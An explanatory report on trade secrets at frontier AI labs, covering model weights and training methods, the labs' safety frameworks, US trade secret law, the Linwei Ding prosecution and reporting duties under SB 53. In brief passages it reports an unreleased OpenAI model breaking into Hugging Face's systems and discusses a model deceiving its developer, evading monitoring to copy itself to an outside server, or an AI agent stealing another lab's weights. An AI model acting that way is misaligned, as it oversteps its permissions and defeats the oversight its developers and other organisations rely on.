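# Leaks of trade secrets from frontier AI labs: what counts, and what must be reported

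## What frontier AI labs keep secret, and how they describe it

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. These companies sell access to their models and publish some of their research, but they keep secret most of what a competitor would need to make the same product: the finished model, its design, how it was trained, and much of its training data. Such information is legally a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

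These secrets can get out when an engineer copies files before moving to a rival, a supplier leaves a server unsecured, or somebody explains too much over dinner. Whether a leak is theft, and whether the lab must report it, depends on what got out, how, and which law applies.

### Weights, architecture, training methods and data

Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. OpenAI calls them "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files" in a passage that appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*. A lab holds these files on the machines where it trains the model and on the servers that answer customers. The servers are harder to isolate because customers need to reach the model over a network. Anyone who copies the files can run the model, given enough chips, without paying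 to train it. They can also retrain it, and Google DeepMind (2025) warned that access to weights allows the removal of most safeguards, such as measures that stop a model from helping someone build a weapon. The files also reveal much of the model's design, because the shapes of the arrays follow the layout of the neural network.

That design, called the architecture, includes how many layers the network has, how wide they are, how they connect, and which parts switch on for a given input. It exists in source code, configuration files, and the memory of the people who chose it. A rival that learned a lab's architecture could not run anything with it, but could build its next model along the same lines and skip the failed experiments that led there. It would still have to find the data and pay for the computation.

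Training methods include the order in which a model sees its data, hyperparameters (settings such as how large a correction the model makes after each batch of examples), and the schemes for rewarding good answers. A rival who has these methods can reach the same performance with less computation, or build a better model for the same money. A lab cannot protect them by locking a single location. RAND, an American research institute, groups them with architecture as "algorithmic insights". Its *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* describes these insights as spread across code, documents, conversations and people, so a brief chat can be enough to pass one on.

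Private datasets are collections that a lab has bought, licensed, cleaned or commissioned. They include text and code, answers and ratings that the lab pays people to write, and records of how customers use its products. The lab stores these datasets, and the firms that produce some of the data also hold parts of them. A rival could train on a copied dataset immediately, whatever architecture its own models use. Some of the data also contains other people's secrets, because customers type confidential information into chatbots.

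The value of each kind of secret depends on who gets it. Almost anyone with the hardware can use stolen weights immediately. A stolen method or design is useful only to someone who already has the chips, staff and money to train a large model, which in practice means another lab or a government.

### Leak, theft, exposure and breach

Journalists often use "leak", "theft", "exposure" and "breach" as if they were synonyms. "Leak" is the broadest term, covering any event, deliberate or accidental, in which secret material reaches someone not authorised to have it. Theft is narrower, since someone has to take the material without any right to it. The term in trade secret law is "misappropriation", which also covers some wrongful disclosure and use. Exposure is a condition in which outsiders could have reached the material, but nobody has proof that anyone copied it. A breach is an intrusion into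 a system, whether or not the intruder takes anything of value.

A headline writer could easily use "a leak at an AI lab" for two different kinds of event. In the first, an engineer puts a folder of training code on a server that anyone can open. The code is exposed for as long as it sits there, and if a stranger downloads it, it has leaked. There was no breach, because the stranger did not have to get past any security. Whether the stranger stole the code is a legal question. In the second, a hacker breaks into the staff email system and reads only about an office move. That is a breach, but no trade secret has leaked.

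A frontier lab's model can also cause a serious breach of another company's systems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) concerns an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of material out of its secure storage. Security staff distinguish it from exposure because it can mean that a model has been stolen. A directory is exposed if an intruder could read it, and exfiltrated if the intruder also sent it to an outside server.

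### Three senses of "reportable"

Strictly, an event is reportable when a specific rule requires the lab to notify a specific authority. The rules that matter most for frontier labs are California's SB 53 (the 2025 Transparency in Frontier AI Act), New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. People also use "reportable" more loosely. A company lawyer may mean that an event is worth taking to a court or the police, and an editor may mean that it is worth a news story.

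OpenAI issued its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. Under the framework, the company's response to an incident includes checking whether any law requires a report and whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable", including under voluntary promises. OpenAI has one plan for AI safety incidents, which covers more than the legal categories, and another for cybersecurity incidents, some of which it may also have to report. The theft of a model's weights could plausibly fall under either plan, or both.

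An event often counts as a leak in one of the three senses but not the others. A researcher who takes a folder of training code has given the lab strong grounds for a lawsuit, and perhaps a criminal complaint, but may not have created any duty to report to an AI regulator. A rumour about the size of an unreleased model is newsworthy, but usually gives the lab neither grounds to sue nor a duty to report. A lab might also have to notify an authority about an event that it would never sue over and that no newspaper hears of. Accusing a lab of never reporting a leak is therefore serious only if someone can name the rule that required a report. A lab that says it had nothing to report may be describing its legal duties accurately while leaving out an important loss.

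### How the labs describe their secrets

OpenAI gave the best-known justification for secrecy in its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The report disclosed that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the standard type of network for language models, and that OpenAI had trained it on public and licensed data and then adjusted it with human feedback. It gave no further details about the architecture (including the model's size), hardware, amount of computation, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models, without saying which reason applied to which omission. It said it planned to share more with outside parties who could advise on weighing both concerns against the scientific value of openness. The list of withheld details did not include the model's weights, presumably because nobody expected OpenAI to publish them.

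OpenAI discusses its commercial interests more openly in its later documents. *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* gives priority to protecting unreleased weights because they are "core intellectual property", and says the research systems must protect "algorithmic secrets" too. A security paper for OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme of partnerships with governments, also mentions intellectual property alongside models, promising continuous oversight of everyone with access to them or to OpenAI's information systems.

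OpenAI's internal security seems to go further than either document. According to a Financial Times account summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, the company restricted employees to projects they had specific clearance for, installed biometric access controls, and kept internal systems offline unless an internet connection was explicitly approved. The changes followed accusations that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to give it similar abilities. Clearances and offline systems do little against distillation, which a rival can do through the public product, so they make more sense as protection for files and know-how.

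Anthropic has long argued for protecting more than model weights. *Frontier Model Security*, an early statement of this position, asked governments and labs to protect models, weights "and the research that feeds into them" far beyond normal commercial practice, because the technology could upset the balance of economic and military power between states.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later put a dollar value on that research in a public interview in March 2025, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said that many of the labs' algorithmic secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was discussing industrial espionage, one of the issues covered by the proposals Anthropic had sent to the White House's science office. He added that people were surely trying to steal these secrets and might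 be succeeding, and that the companies needed more help from the US government.

The figure is plausible. In the same interview, Amodei described training costs rising from $100 million towards $1 billion and then $10 billion. A code change that saves a tenth of the computation on a $1 billion training run is worth $100 million the first time it is used. But Amodei also estimated that better algorithms and other efficiencies were cutting the cost of a given level of ability about fourfold every year, so a two-year-old trick may be worth very little to a rival that has kept up.

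The remark is weak evidence of actual theft, since Amodei named no secret, thief or incident and was asking for public help in protecting a private company's property. But it is about as direct a description as any on the public record of what a lab thinks it has to lose. Its concern with a few lines of code also contrasts with the labs' formal commitments, which focus much more on files of weights.

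### What the safety frameworks protect

Each of the three labs publishes a safety framework that sets out which dangerous capabilities the lab watches for and what protections it intends to apply when a model has them. All three frameworks cover security because, as Google DeepMind explained, safeguards on a model are worth little if someone can steal the model and remove them.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the narrowest definition of what it protects. Its security measures are meant to prevent the exfiltration or unauthorised modification of model weights, and the definition does not include training methods or datasets.

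In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the harm to avoid is likewise catastrophe "via theft of model weights", and the policy treats stolen and modified weights together. In October 2024, Anthropic did cover methods in a list of planned controls for a level of protection it calls ASL-3. The list (Anthropic, 2026) included clearance levels for employees' access to "training techniques and hyperparameters", monitoring of access to weights and "high value IP", and decoys, including fake weights, to catch intruders. But Anthropic called these descriptions non-binding, and the test for ASL-3 itself concerned only attempts to steal weights.

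Anthropic's current list of goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026), is a little wider. By July 2027, Anthropic aims to harden its systems against attempts to compromise "our model weights, model training, etc." Compromising model training could mean stealing the training methods or tampering with the training. The roadmap defines the aim of security as preventing theft, sabotage and manipulation of models, so the goal covers tampering at least as much as theft. By January 2027, Anthropic also wants central records of all its critical development work, which AI would search for signs of theft and suspicious insiders. Those records would presumably hold much of the company's know-how in one place, so they would need protection too.

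OpenAI is the only one of the three whose framework names data among the things to protect. The Frontier Governance Framework describes the company's "critical assets" as "including" weights, training data and customer data. The list omits training methods and architecture, but the word "including" suggests it may not be complete, and OpenAI's description of its research systems shows that it protects them too. OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework*, a voluntary policy from April 2025, requires layered defences, strict access limits and outside audits for models with high-risk capabilities. It focuses on access to the models and their misuse. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting that policy.

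The frameworks deal with catastrophic risk, so a lab could lose its most valuable training method and still keep all its public security commitments. Labs may still protect their methods for other reasons, and Google DeepMind says in its framework that other security considerations may lead to stricter measures than the framework requires. These documents therefore cover much less than what the labs consider secret.

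The frameworks also differ on which attackers they cover. Anthropic's earlier policy had the most explicit list, which is preserved in the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*. ASL-3 was meant to protect against hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, ordinary employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state. Until May 2025, according to Anthropic's change log, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

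This gap is important for trade secrets because a skilled employee with legitimate access is best placed to take a method. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic takes insiders far more seriously, but mostly in recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that, once AI can automate the work of top research teams, labs be able to withstand top-tier states and malicious insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive. It says weights would then need protection at roughly SL4, the fourth of five security levels on RAND's scale. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally, but it firmly commits to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

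Google DeepMind's security standard for misuse risks is lower on the same scale. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on the Frontier Risk newsletter, describes the new standard as RAND's second level plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The analysis welcomes the higher bar but objects that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgment. The objection has some merit, because Google DeepMind can accept a lower level of security that it judges adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. OpenAI plans for "external and internal adversaries" without ranking them by skill, and lists screening, training and monitoring of employees and contractors among its defences.

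### Profit, national security and safety

OpenAI gave two reasons for secrecy in 2023, competition and safety, and labs now regularly add a third, national security. All three apply to some losses. If a hostile government copied the weights of a model that can help design weapons, the lab would lose money, its home country would lose an advantage, and the world would be less safe. A lab can reasonably give more than one reason for protecting such weights.

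Preventing catastrophe and protecting profit are both reasons to secure model weights, but they lead to different conclusions when the potential thief is a careful competitor. Anthropic's recommendations make an exception for developers under a credible industry-wide safety regime, who would not need to treat each other as threats to their model weights. This makes sense for preventing catastrophe, because a careful competitor with a stolen model is not much more dangerous than the careful company it stole from, but the theft would still be disastrous for profits. Google DeepMind's framework also makes an exception, allowing the open release of weights where the company judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. Publishing the weights would end their trade secret status, so the framework does not protect secrecy for its own sake.

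Safety research is the hardest case, because secrecy there can do direct harm. Google DeepMind calls the safety and security of frontier models "a global public good" and observes that some protections lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. A lab that discovers such a protection and keeps it private leaves everyone else's models more dangerous than they need to be. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic published all its work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, so that others could benefit. He also said that the work had no commercial value for about its first four years, so publishing it was creditable but gave up little commercially. A lab would give up more by publishing a technique that makes models both safer and better.

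Anthropic has openly acknowledged that commercial interests limit what it discloses. In a goal now archived in *Previous goals* (2026), it committed to being as open as it could about its tests of how its models behave while "protecting our IP around the development of model capabilities". Labs also cite both commercial and safety reasons for redacting their safety documents. OpenAI reserves the right to redact test results to protect "intellectual property or safety". Anthropic lists legal duties (including export controls and national security restrictions), trade secrets and training methods, public safety, and personal privacy. Outsiders usually cannot tell which of these reasons explains a given redaction, and a company under commercial pressure has a strong incentive to describe a business secret as a dangerous one.

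As a partial remedy, Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to justify it briefly. It also plans to show nearly complete versions of its risk reports to outside reviewers, who would state publicly whether the redactions reasonably balance the company's interests against the public's. The reviewers may not reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. Anthropic commits to such a review only when its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for one, or when a report covers a model capable of automating AI research and the redactions would stop a reader from judging the risk.

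## When information is a trade secret and taking it is theft

In the United States, the same definition of a trade secret applies in federal prosecutions and in the federal lawsuits that owners have been able to bring since the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA). The definition is in section 1839 of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2021). State trade secret laws also continue to apply. Information must meet every element of the federal definition. If one is missing, taking the information may still break a contract or some other law, but it is not misappropriation of a trade secret.

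### The elements of the definition

Almost any kind of useful information can qualify as a trade secret. The statute covers "all forms and types" of business, scientific and technical information, including formulas, methods, processes, compilations and code, however the owner stores it. A weights file fits easily, even though a computer produced the numbers, because the definition does not depend on who or what created the information. A training recipe (the full set of training methods behind a model) is a method or process, and a dataset is a compilation.

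The information can also be intangible, so it need not be written down. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for California and other western states, facts that an employee has memorised can be trade secrets, but the employee's personal skills are not. This distinction is hard to apply in AI research. A researcher who leaves a lab remembering the exact settings of an unreleased model's training run may be taking a trade secret, but being good at guessing such settings is a skill.

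The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. This is usually easy for weights, because few employees need to copy the files and the lab can restrict access to them. The measures probably don't have to be able to stop a foreign intelligence service, so a lab could fall short of its own safety framework and still meet this requirement. A recipe is harder to protect because many people need to know parts of it to do their jobs, so the lab has to rely on confidentiality agreements, training and limits on who can open which documents. For a dataset, much depends on the lab's contracts with the firms that produce or label the data.

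Courts can be forgiving about gaps in how a company protects its secrets. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) describes a dispute in which a company called Neuron had shown investors and potential partners images of its product's components, in slides marked confidential but without any non-disclosure agreement. A federal court in northern California refused to throw the claim out before trial because "implicit business expectations" of confidentiality can be enough at that stage, though Neuron would still have to persuade a jury.

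The information must also have independent economic value, actual or potential, because others do not know it. The weights of a model that earns money clearly have such value. Potential value covers unreleased models, and probably records of failed experiments too, since a rival could use them to avoid the same mistakes. A dataset that anyone can license may be worth a lot, but its value does not come from secrecy. An AI method may be worthless by the time of the trial, but that does not help a thief much, because the information only has to qualify at the time of the misappropriation.

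The last two elements are that the information is neither generally known to those who could profit from it nor "readily ascertainable" by them through proper means. For a frontier lab, that mainly means other labs, so a technique that every lab uses is not a trade secret even if nobody outside the industry has heard of it.

In *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026), the Ninth Circuit made DTSA claims harder for owners to prove by ruling that they must show their secrets were not readily ascertainable. The jury instruction in the case described readily ascertainable information as anything a person could lawfully obtain, develop, reverse-engineer or compile "without significant difficulty, effort, or expense". Three senior engineers had left Comet, which makes components for chip-making equipment, to work for a competitor, XP Power. They took thousands of confidential files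 and delivered complete designs for new products in nine days. A jury awarded Comet $40 million, but the Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial because the trial judge had told the jury that XP had to prove the secrets were readily ascertainable. California's statute does put that burden on the defendant.

Weights should pass this test easily, since the lawful way to get a comparable file is to pay for training a comparable model. Commissioned answers and customer records pass as well, but a plain copy of public web pages may not. Recipes are harder to judge because the labs read the same papers and work on the same problems, so a competent rival might find a given trick in a week of cheap experiments. If so, the trick isn't a trade secret, however carefully the lab guarded it. A lab suing under federal law would have to show that finding the trick took real effort, and its records of failed runs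 might be the best evidence.

### Secrets made of public parts

Most training recipes contain a lot of published research. A lab can still have a trade secret in the combination, because the definition includes compilations and the lab can claim the selection and arrangement without claiming each part. Suppose researchers have published twenty ways to improve a training run, and a lab has found five that work especially well together. There are 15,504 ways to choose five from twenty, even before adjusting the settings, which is too many for anyone to test at full scale. A rival that knows all twenty methods therefore still doesn't know which five to combine.

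A good rival would run small experiments, rule out the obvious failures and guess well rather than test every option. The legal question is how much difficulty and expense would remain after that, which will vary by recipe.

The owner must also specify the combination. A lab cannot claim "how we train models" as a single secret, because a jury could not tell which parts were public or what the defendant took. Comet originally alleged twenty trade secrets but went to trial on five, at the judge's urging.

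### Misappropriation

Under the DTSA, a person can misappropriate a trade secret by acquiring, disclosing or using it. Acquisition counts if the person knows, or has reason to know, that someone obtained the secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery, deception, spying or breach of a duty of secrecy. Disclosure or use counts if the person has no consent and obtained the secret improperly, owed a duty to protect it, or had reason to know that it came from someone who had obtained it improperly or owed such a duty. A lab that knowingly uses a file its new employee stole is therefore liable along with the employee. Hiring the employee does not by itself make the lab liable. *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that a judge distinguished asking a new hire about past work from encouraging theft.

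An owner can sue before anyone has made a product. XP had not released anything based on Comet's secrets by the time of the trial, so Comet asked for the research costs XP had avoided. The jury's award included $20 million on that basis. The appeal court's main opinion did not decide whether the award was proper. If courts accept this measure of damages, a lab could bring a very large claim over a secret like the "few lines of code" that Dario Amodei valued at $100 million.

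Such suits can also concern data. In April 2026 a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before trial, in a case between two firms that label data for AI companies. According to Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026), the order barred the defendants from using, disclosing or destroying confidential data that they had allegedly obtained while interviewing and hiring one of the plaintiff's employees.

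The statute does not count reverse engineering or independent derivation as improper means. A lab that takes apart a product it bought lawfully, or reaches the same recipe through its own experiments, is not liable to the lab that holds the secret. A patent is stronger here because its owner can stop even an independent inventor, but getting one requires publishing the invention. Distillation is hard to classify because it resembles both lawful study of a product and a breach of the terms on which the lab sold access. The chapter also gives whistleblowers immunity for certain confidential disclosures.

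Under these rules, a stranger who downloads training code from a server that an engineer left open may not have used improper means, because the stranger did not bribe, deceive or break in. But if the stranger realises, or should realise, that the code is a trade secret that became available by mistake, using it or passing it on can still be misappropriation. The lab would also have to show that it took reasonable measures to keep the code secret, despite the open server. One engineer's carelessness probably would not defeat the claim, but leaving the server open for a year after a warning might.

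The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 has similar rules. It requires secrecy, commercial value and reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and it permits independent discovery and reverse engineering. Its definition explicitly covers a combination of information that is secret "in the precise configuration and assembly of its components". The main difference is that the directive provides only for civil claims, so each member state decides whether taking a trade secret is also a crime.

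### What prosecutors must prove

To convict someone of theft of trade secrets under section 1832, a US prosecutor must prove that the defendant intended to turn the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. Each count carries up to ten years in prison. A US company suing under the DTSA does not have to show that the defendant wanted to profit or to harm it.

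For economic espionage, under section 1831, the defendant must instead intend or know that the offence will benefit a foreign government, a body it controls or one of its agents. The benefit does not have to be economic, and the maximum prison sentence is fifteen years.

These requirements could matter in a leak of weights. If an employee posted a model online because they believed no company should control it, the lab could sue. But a prosecutor charging theft of trade secrets would have to argue that the employee intended the people who downloaded the model to benefit economically. That argument is plausible, but less obvious than it would be if the employee had taken the model to a competitor.

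### United States v. Linwei Ding

The main criminal case so far concerns Linwei Ding, an engineer whom Google hired in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. His job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding began copying them in May 2022. He pasted material into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account, a method that helped him avoid immediate detection. By May 2023 he had uploaded more than 1,000 files.

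Weeks after the first upload, the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, wrote to Ding about a job as its chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023, Ding had founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan, which planned to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. A document he circulated there cited his experience with Google's platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

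Prosecutors sorted the alleged secrets into seven categories. Three concerned TPUs, the AI chips Google designs: the internal specifications of the chip's main components, the design and performance of the chips and the machines built around them, and the software that manages them. Two covered Google's systems for GPUs, the AI chips it buys from another company, one for the machines and one for the software. The last two covered a chip component and software for the SmartNIC, a network card that moves data quickly between machines.

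According to the indictment, Google protected this material by logging file transfers, requiring two-factor authentication, automatically limiting network access for employees travelling to China, and making every employee sign a confidentiality agreement. The system also alerted the security team if someone badged into an office while their account logged in from another place. In December 2023, while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at his request, making it look as though Ding was working from his US office.

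At the trial in San Francisco in January 2026, the defence argued that the 105 documents at issue were not trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that defence lawyer Lora Krsulich told jurors that much of the technology was in Google's public patents, and that Google had labelled even a cartoon "Confidential". Krsulich also argued that the information had little value without Google's billions of dollars of infrastructure. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that the defence added in closing that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the documents, and that some had no confidentiality notice.

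The point about access is the most serious of these. The indictment had claimed that Google restricted the secrets to employees whose duties related to them, which is hard to reconcile with 160,000 people having access. But those people had all promised to keep Google's information confidential, and a company can share a secret with its workforce without making it generally known to competitors. Anything the patents disclosed could not be a trade secret, but a company can patent the principle of a chip and keep the details of its implementation secret.

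The puzzle argument is weaker because the definition only requires that the information be valuable to somebody who could use it, even if few people could do much with a document about linking thousands of chips. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) notes that some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft, which design their own chips and have plenty of infrastructure. The prosecution's experts testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process".

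The defence also stressed that Ding never used, transferred or sold the material. That is relevant to his intent, but section 1832 does not require use. The jury deliberated for three hours and convicted Ding on all fourteen counts on 29 January, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported. He faced one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each of the seven categories.

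### Why the espionage convictions fell

Judge Vince Chhabria refused to dismiss the espionage charges before the trial. Ding had argued that no foreign government sponsored or coordinated the theft, but Chhabria ruled that section 1831 does not require a foreign government to have done either, according to Courthouse News. The government still had to prove what Ding intended or knew, and when.

The timing was decisive because the theft counts covered uploads up to April 2023, but the best evidence of a connection with the Chinese state came from that autumn, when Ding applied to a government talent programme and Zhisuan planned to sell to state-controlled bodies. Prosecutors tried to connect the theft with this later evidence by pointing to Ding's download of the same files to his own computer in December 2023. At a hearing in May 2026, Chhabria doubted that "moving the stuff he already stole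 to a different medium" could be a new theft, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*.

Judge Chhabria upheld Ding's theft convictions in June. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes the judge as finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. On 20 August, Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts, less than seven months after a verdict that an FBI official had called the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

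Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, two lawyers, Adams and Brown (2026), conclude that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof that he intended to help a foreign government. That seems right, but it is somewhat uncomfortable for the labs, because an insider who copies files first and looks for a buyer later may do as much damage as a recruited spy, and on this reasoning the copying alone would not be espionage. Handing the files to a foreign agency later probably would be, because section 1831 also covers sending and communicating a secret. According to The Wire China, prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the material to anyone.

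On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The US government is still pursuing the China connection. In October it sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions do not require the proof of intent that Chhabria found missing.

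### What the case shows about weights and training methods

All seven categories of information Ding took were about the computers on which Google trains its models. They included no model weights, training recipes or datasets. The verdict is therefore only loosely a precedent for AI secrets, and a jury verdict does not bind other courts.

The Ding case is still informative about weights, because a prosecutor could prove nearly every element more easily if the stolen information were weights. No patent discloses a model's weights. It would be very unusual for a lab to give 160,000 people access to its best model's weights. A weights file works by itself on suitable hardware, so the puzzle argument would mostly fail. The prosecutor would still need to prove intent, but Ding's lawyers explained his copies as note-taking, and it would be difficult to explain copying an entire frontier model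 to a personal account that way.

The defence arguments that failed for Ding could well succeed in a case about a training method, especially if other labs had found the same method. Ding's documents described particular chips, machines and programs that Google had built, and jurors could compare them with what was public. A training method may be a short list of choices, most of them known from the literature, that an employee can remember without copying anything. Ding's case does suggest that a jury will convict over design documents without proof that anyone used them. That would help a lab whose employee copied its written training methods, but it would help much less if the employee left having only memorised them.

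### A lab that stays silent

Suppose a lab discovers that an engineer copied its training recipe to a personal account before moving to a rival. The lab cuts off the account's access, gets a signed promise that the engineer has deleted everything, and tells nobody. The engineer may have committed a federal crime, and the lab could probably sue, but trade secret law doesn't require it to. WIPO Lex's *United States Code, Title 18, Part I, Chapter 90* (2016) lists the contents of the federal trade secrets chapter, which include two offences, forfeiture, civil suits and definitions. Nothing in the chapter obliges an owner to report a loss to the police, a regulator, its customers or the public. Any such duty has to come from another law or from a contract.

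A lab has some reasons to keep quiet about a theft. To win in court, it would have to specify what was secret and let the other side's lawyers examine its security, as Google did. Judges can order that the secrets themselves be kept confidential, so embarrassment is likely to be a stronger motive for silence than fear of revealing them. The lab may also worry about investors, or about showing other employees how easy the copying was.

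Settling quietly also carries legal risks. Under the DTSA, an owner has three years to sue from when it discovered the misappropriation, or should have with reasonable diligence. If the rival publishes the recipe in the meantime, it is no longer a trade secret. A defendant in a later case could also cite the quiet settlement as evidence that the lab's measures were not reasonable. These reasons to act appeal to the lab's own interest, and they may not persuade a lab that thinks the recipe will be obsolete in a year.

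Google's experience suggests that a signed promise offers little protection. Google noticed an upload by Ding in early December 2023, and on 8 December he signed an affidavit saying he had deleted all the company's information. He did not mention the 1,000 or more files from the previous year. Google found those only at the end of the month, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. Eight days later, the FBI searched his home. According to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, Google had reported the theft, but the article gives no source. Google has said that it cooperated with law enforcement.

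Google would not have broken trade secret law if it had accepted the affidavit, let Ding resign and never looked further. Nor would a lab that did the same after losing the weights of a model that could help someone build a weapon. Trade secret law treats the lab as the injured party, even if most of the danger is to other people.

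## Which leaks the law requires labs to report

Trade secret law doesn't require a lab to report a theft, but four other sets of rules can. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report "critical safety incidents", and the European Union's AI Act requires them to report "serious incidents". A US securities rule, Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, requires public companies to tell investors about important security incidents. Legislators wrote the AI laws to prevent disasters, and the securities rule exists to inform shareholders. None of these rules is meant to protect a lab's secrets, so a lab can lose something very valuable without having to report it.

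| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) | Form 8-K, Item 1.05 (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Reportable if the theft results in death or bodily injury | Same as California | Probably reportable without any injury | Reportable if material to investors |
| Stolen methods or data | Outside the rule | Outside the rule | Unclear | Reportable if material to investors |
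| Who reports | Developers, for models above 10²⁶ training operations | Same, if the model has a link to New York | Providers of the most capable models on the EU market | Companies that file reports with the SEC |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The SEC and the public |
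| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Five days for a serious breach, under the Code | Four business days after the company decides the incident is material |
| Publicity | Confidential, with anonymised yearly figures | Confidential, with anonymised yearly figures | Confidential | Public |
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | Since December 2023 |

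### Stolen weights in California and New York

SB 53 applies to frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident, only one of which is about theft. Accessing, modifying or exfiltrating a frontier model's weights without authorisation counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The other three are harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury caused by loss of control over a model, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls.

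Suppose criminals copy a model in March, remove its safeguards, and use it in November to help make a poison that kills someone. The lab has nothing to report in March. The theft becomes a critical safety incident in November, and the lab's 15 days to report it start only when the lab discovers this. That may require investigators to find the model on the killers' computers and work out where it came from. The act also doesn't specify how directly the theft must cause the injury.

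If a critical safety incident puts anyone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the reporting deadline shortens to 24 hours, and the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Read literally, this rule doesn't cover a thief who threatens to use a stolen model in an attack tomorrow. The event must already be a critical safety incident, and the theft doesn't meet that definition because it hasn't injured anyone yet. Any sensible lab would call the police anyway, and a court might read the rule more broadly, but the text doesn't clearly require the call.

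The deception clause is broader because it doesn't require an injury. It applies when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". If a model tricked the lab's monitoring and copied itself to an outside server, the lab might have to report it the same month, but not if a spy tricked the monitoring and copied the same files. The stolen copy could be more dangerous in the spy's hands, though the distinction makes sense in a law about dangerous models.

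The definition of catastrophic risk also includes a risk of more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property, including intangible property, from a single incident in which a model commits theft without meaningful human oversight. An AI agent's theft of another lab's weights might qualify, if the weights were worth that much and copying them counts as a loss. In that case the agent's developer would have to report it, but the lab whose weights were stolen would not.

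California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident more broadly in the part that protects employees who raise safety concerns. There, the definition also includes theft of weights that results in "damage to, or loss of, property". This broader definition doesn't change what a developer must report.

SB 53 could still affect a lab that loses weights even if no one is injured. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights. If a lab's framework promised to tell the government about any theft of weights, breaking that promise would violate the act. Without such a promise, a large developer can stay silent about a theft, but it may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, such as falsely claiming that its protections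 worked.

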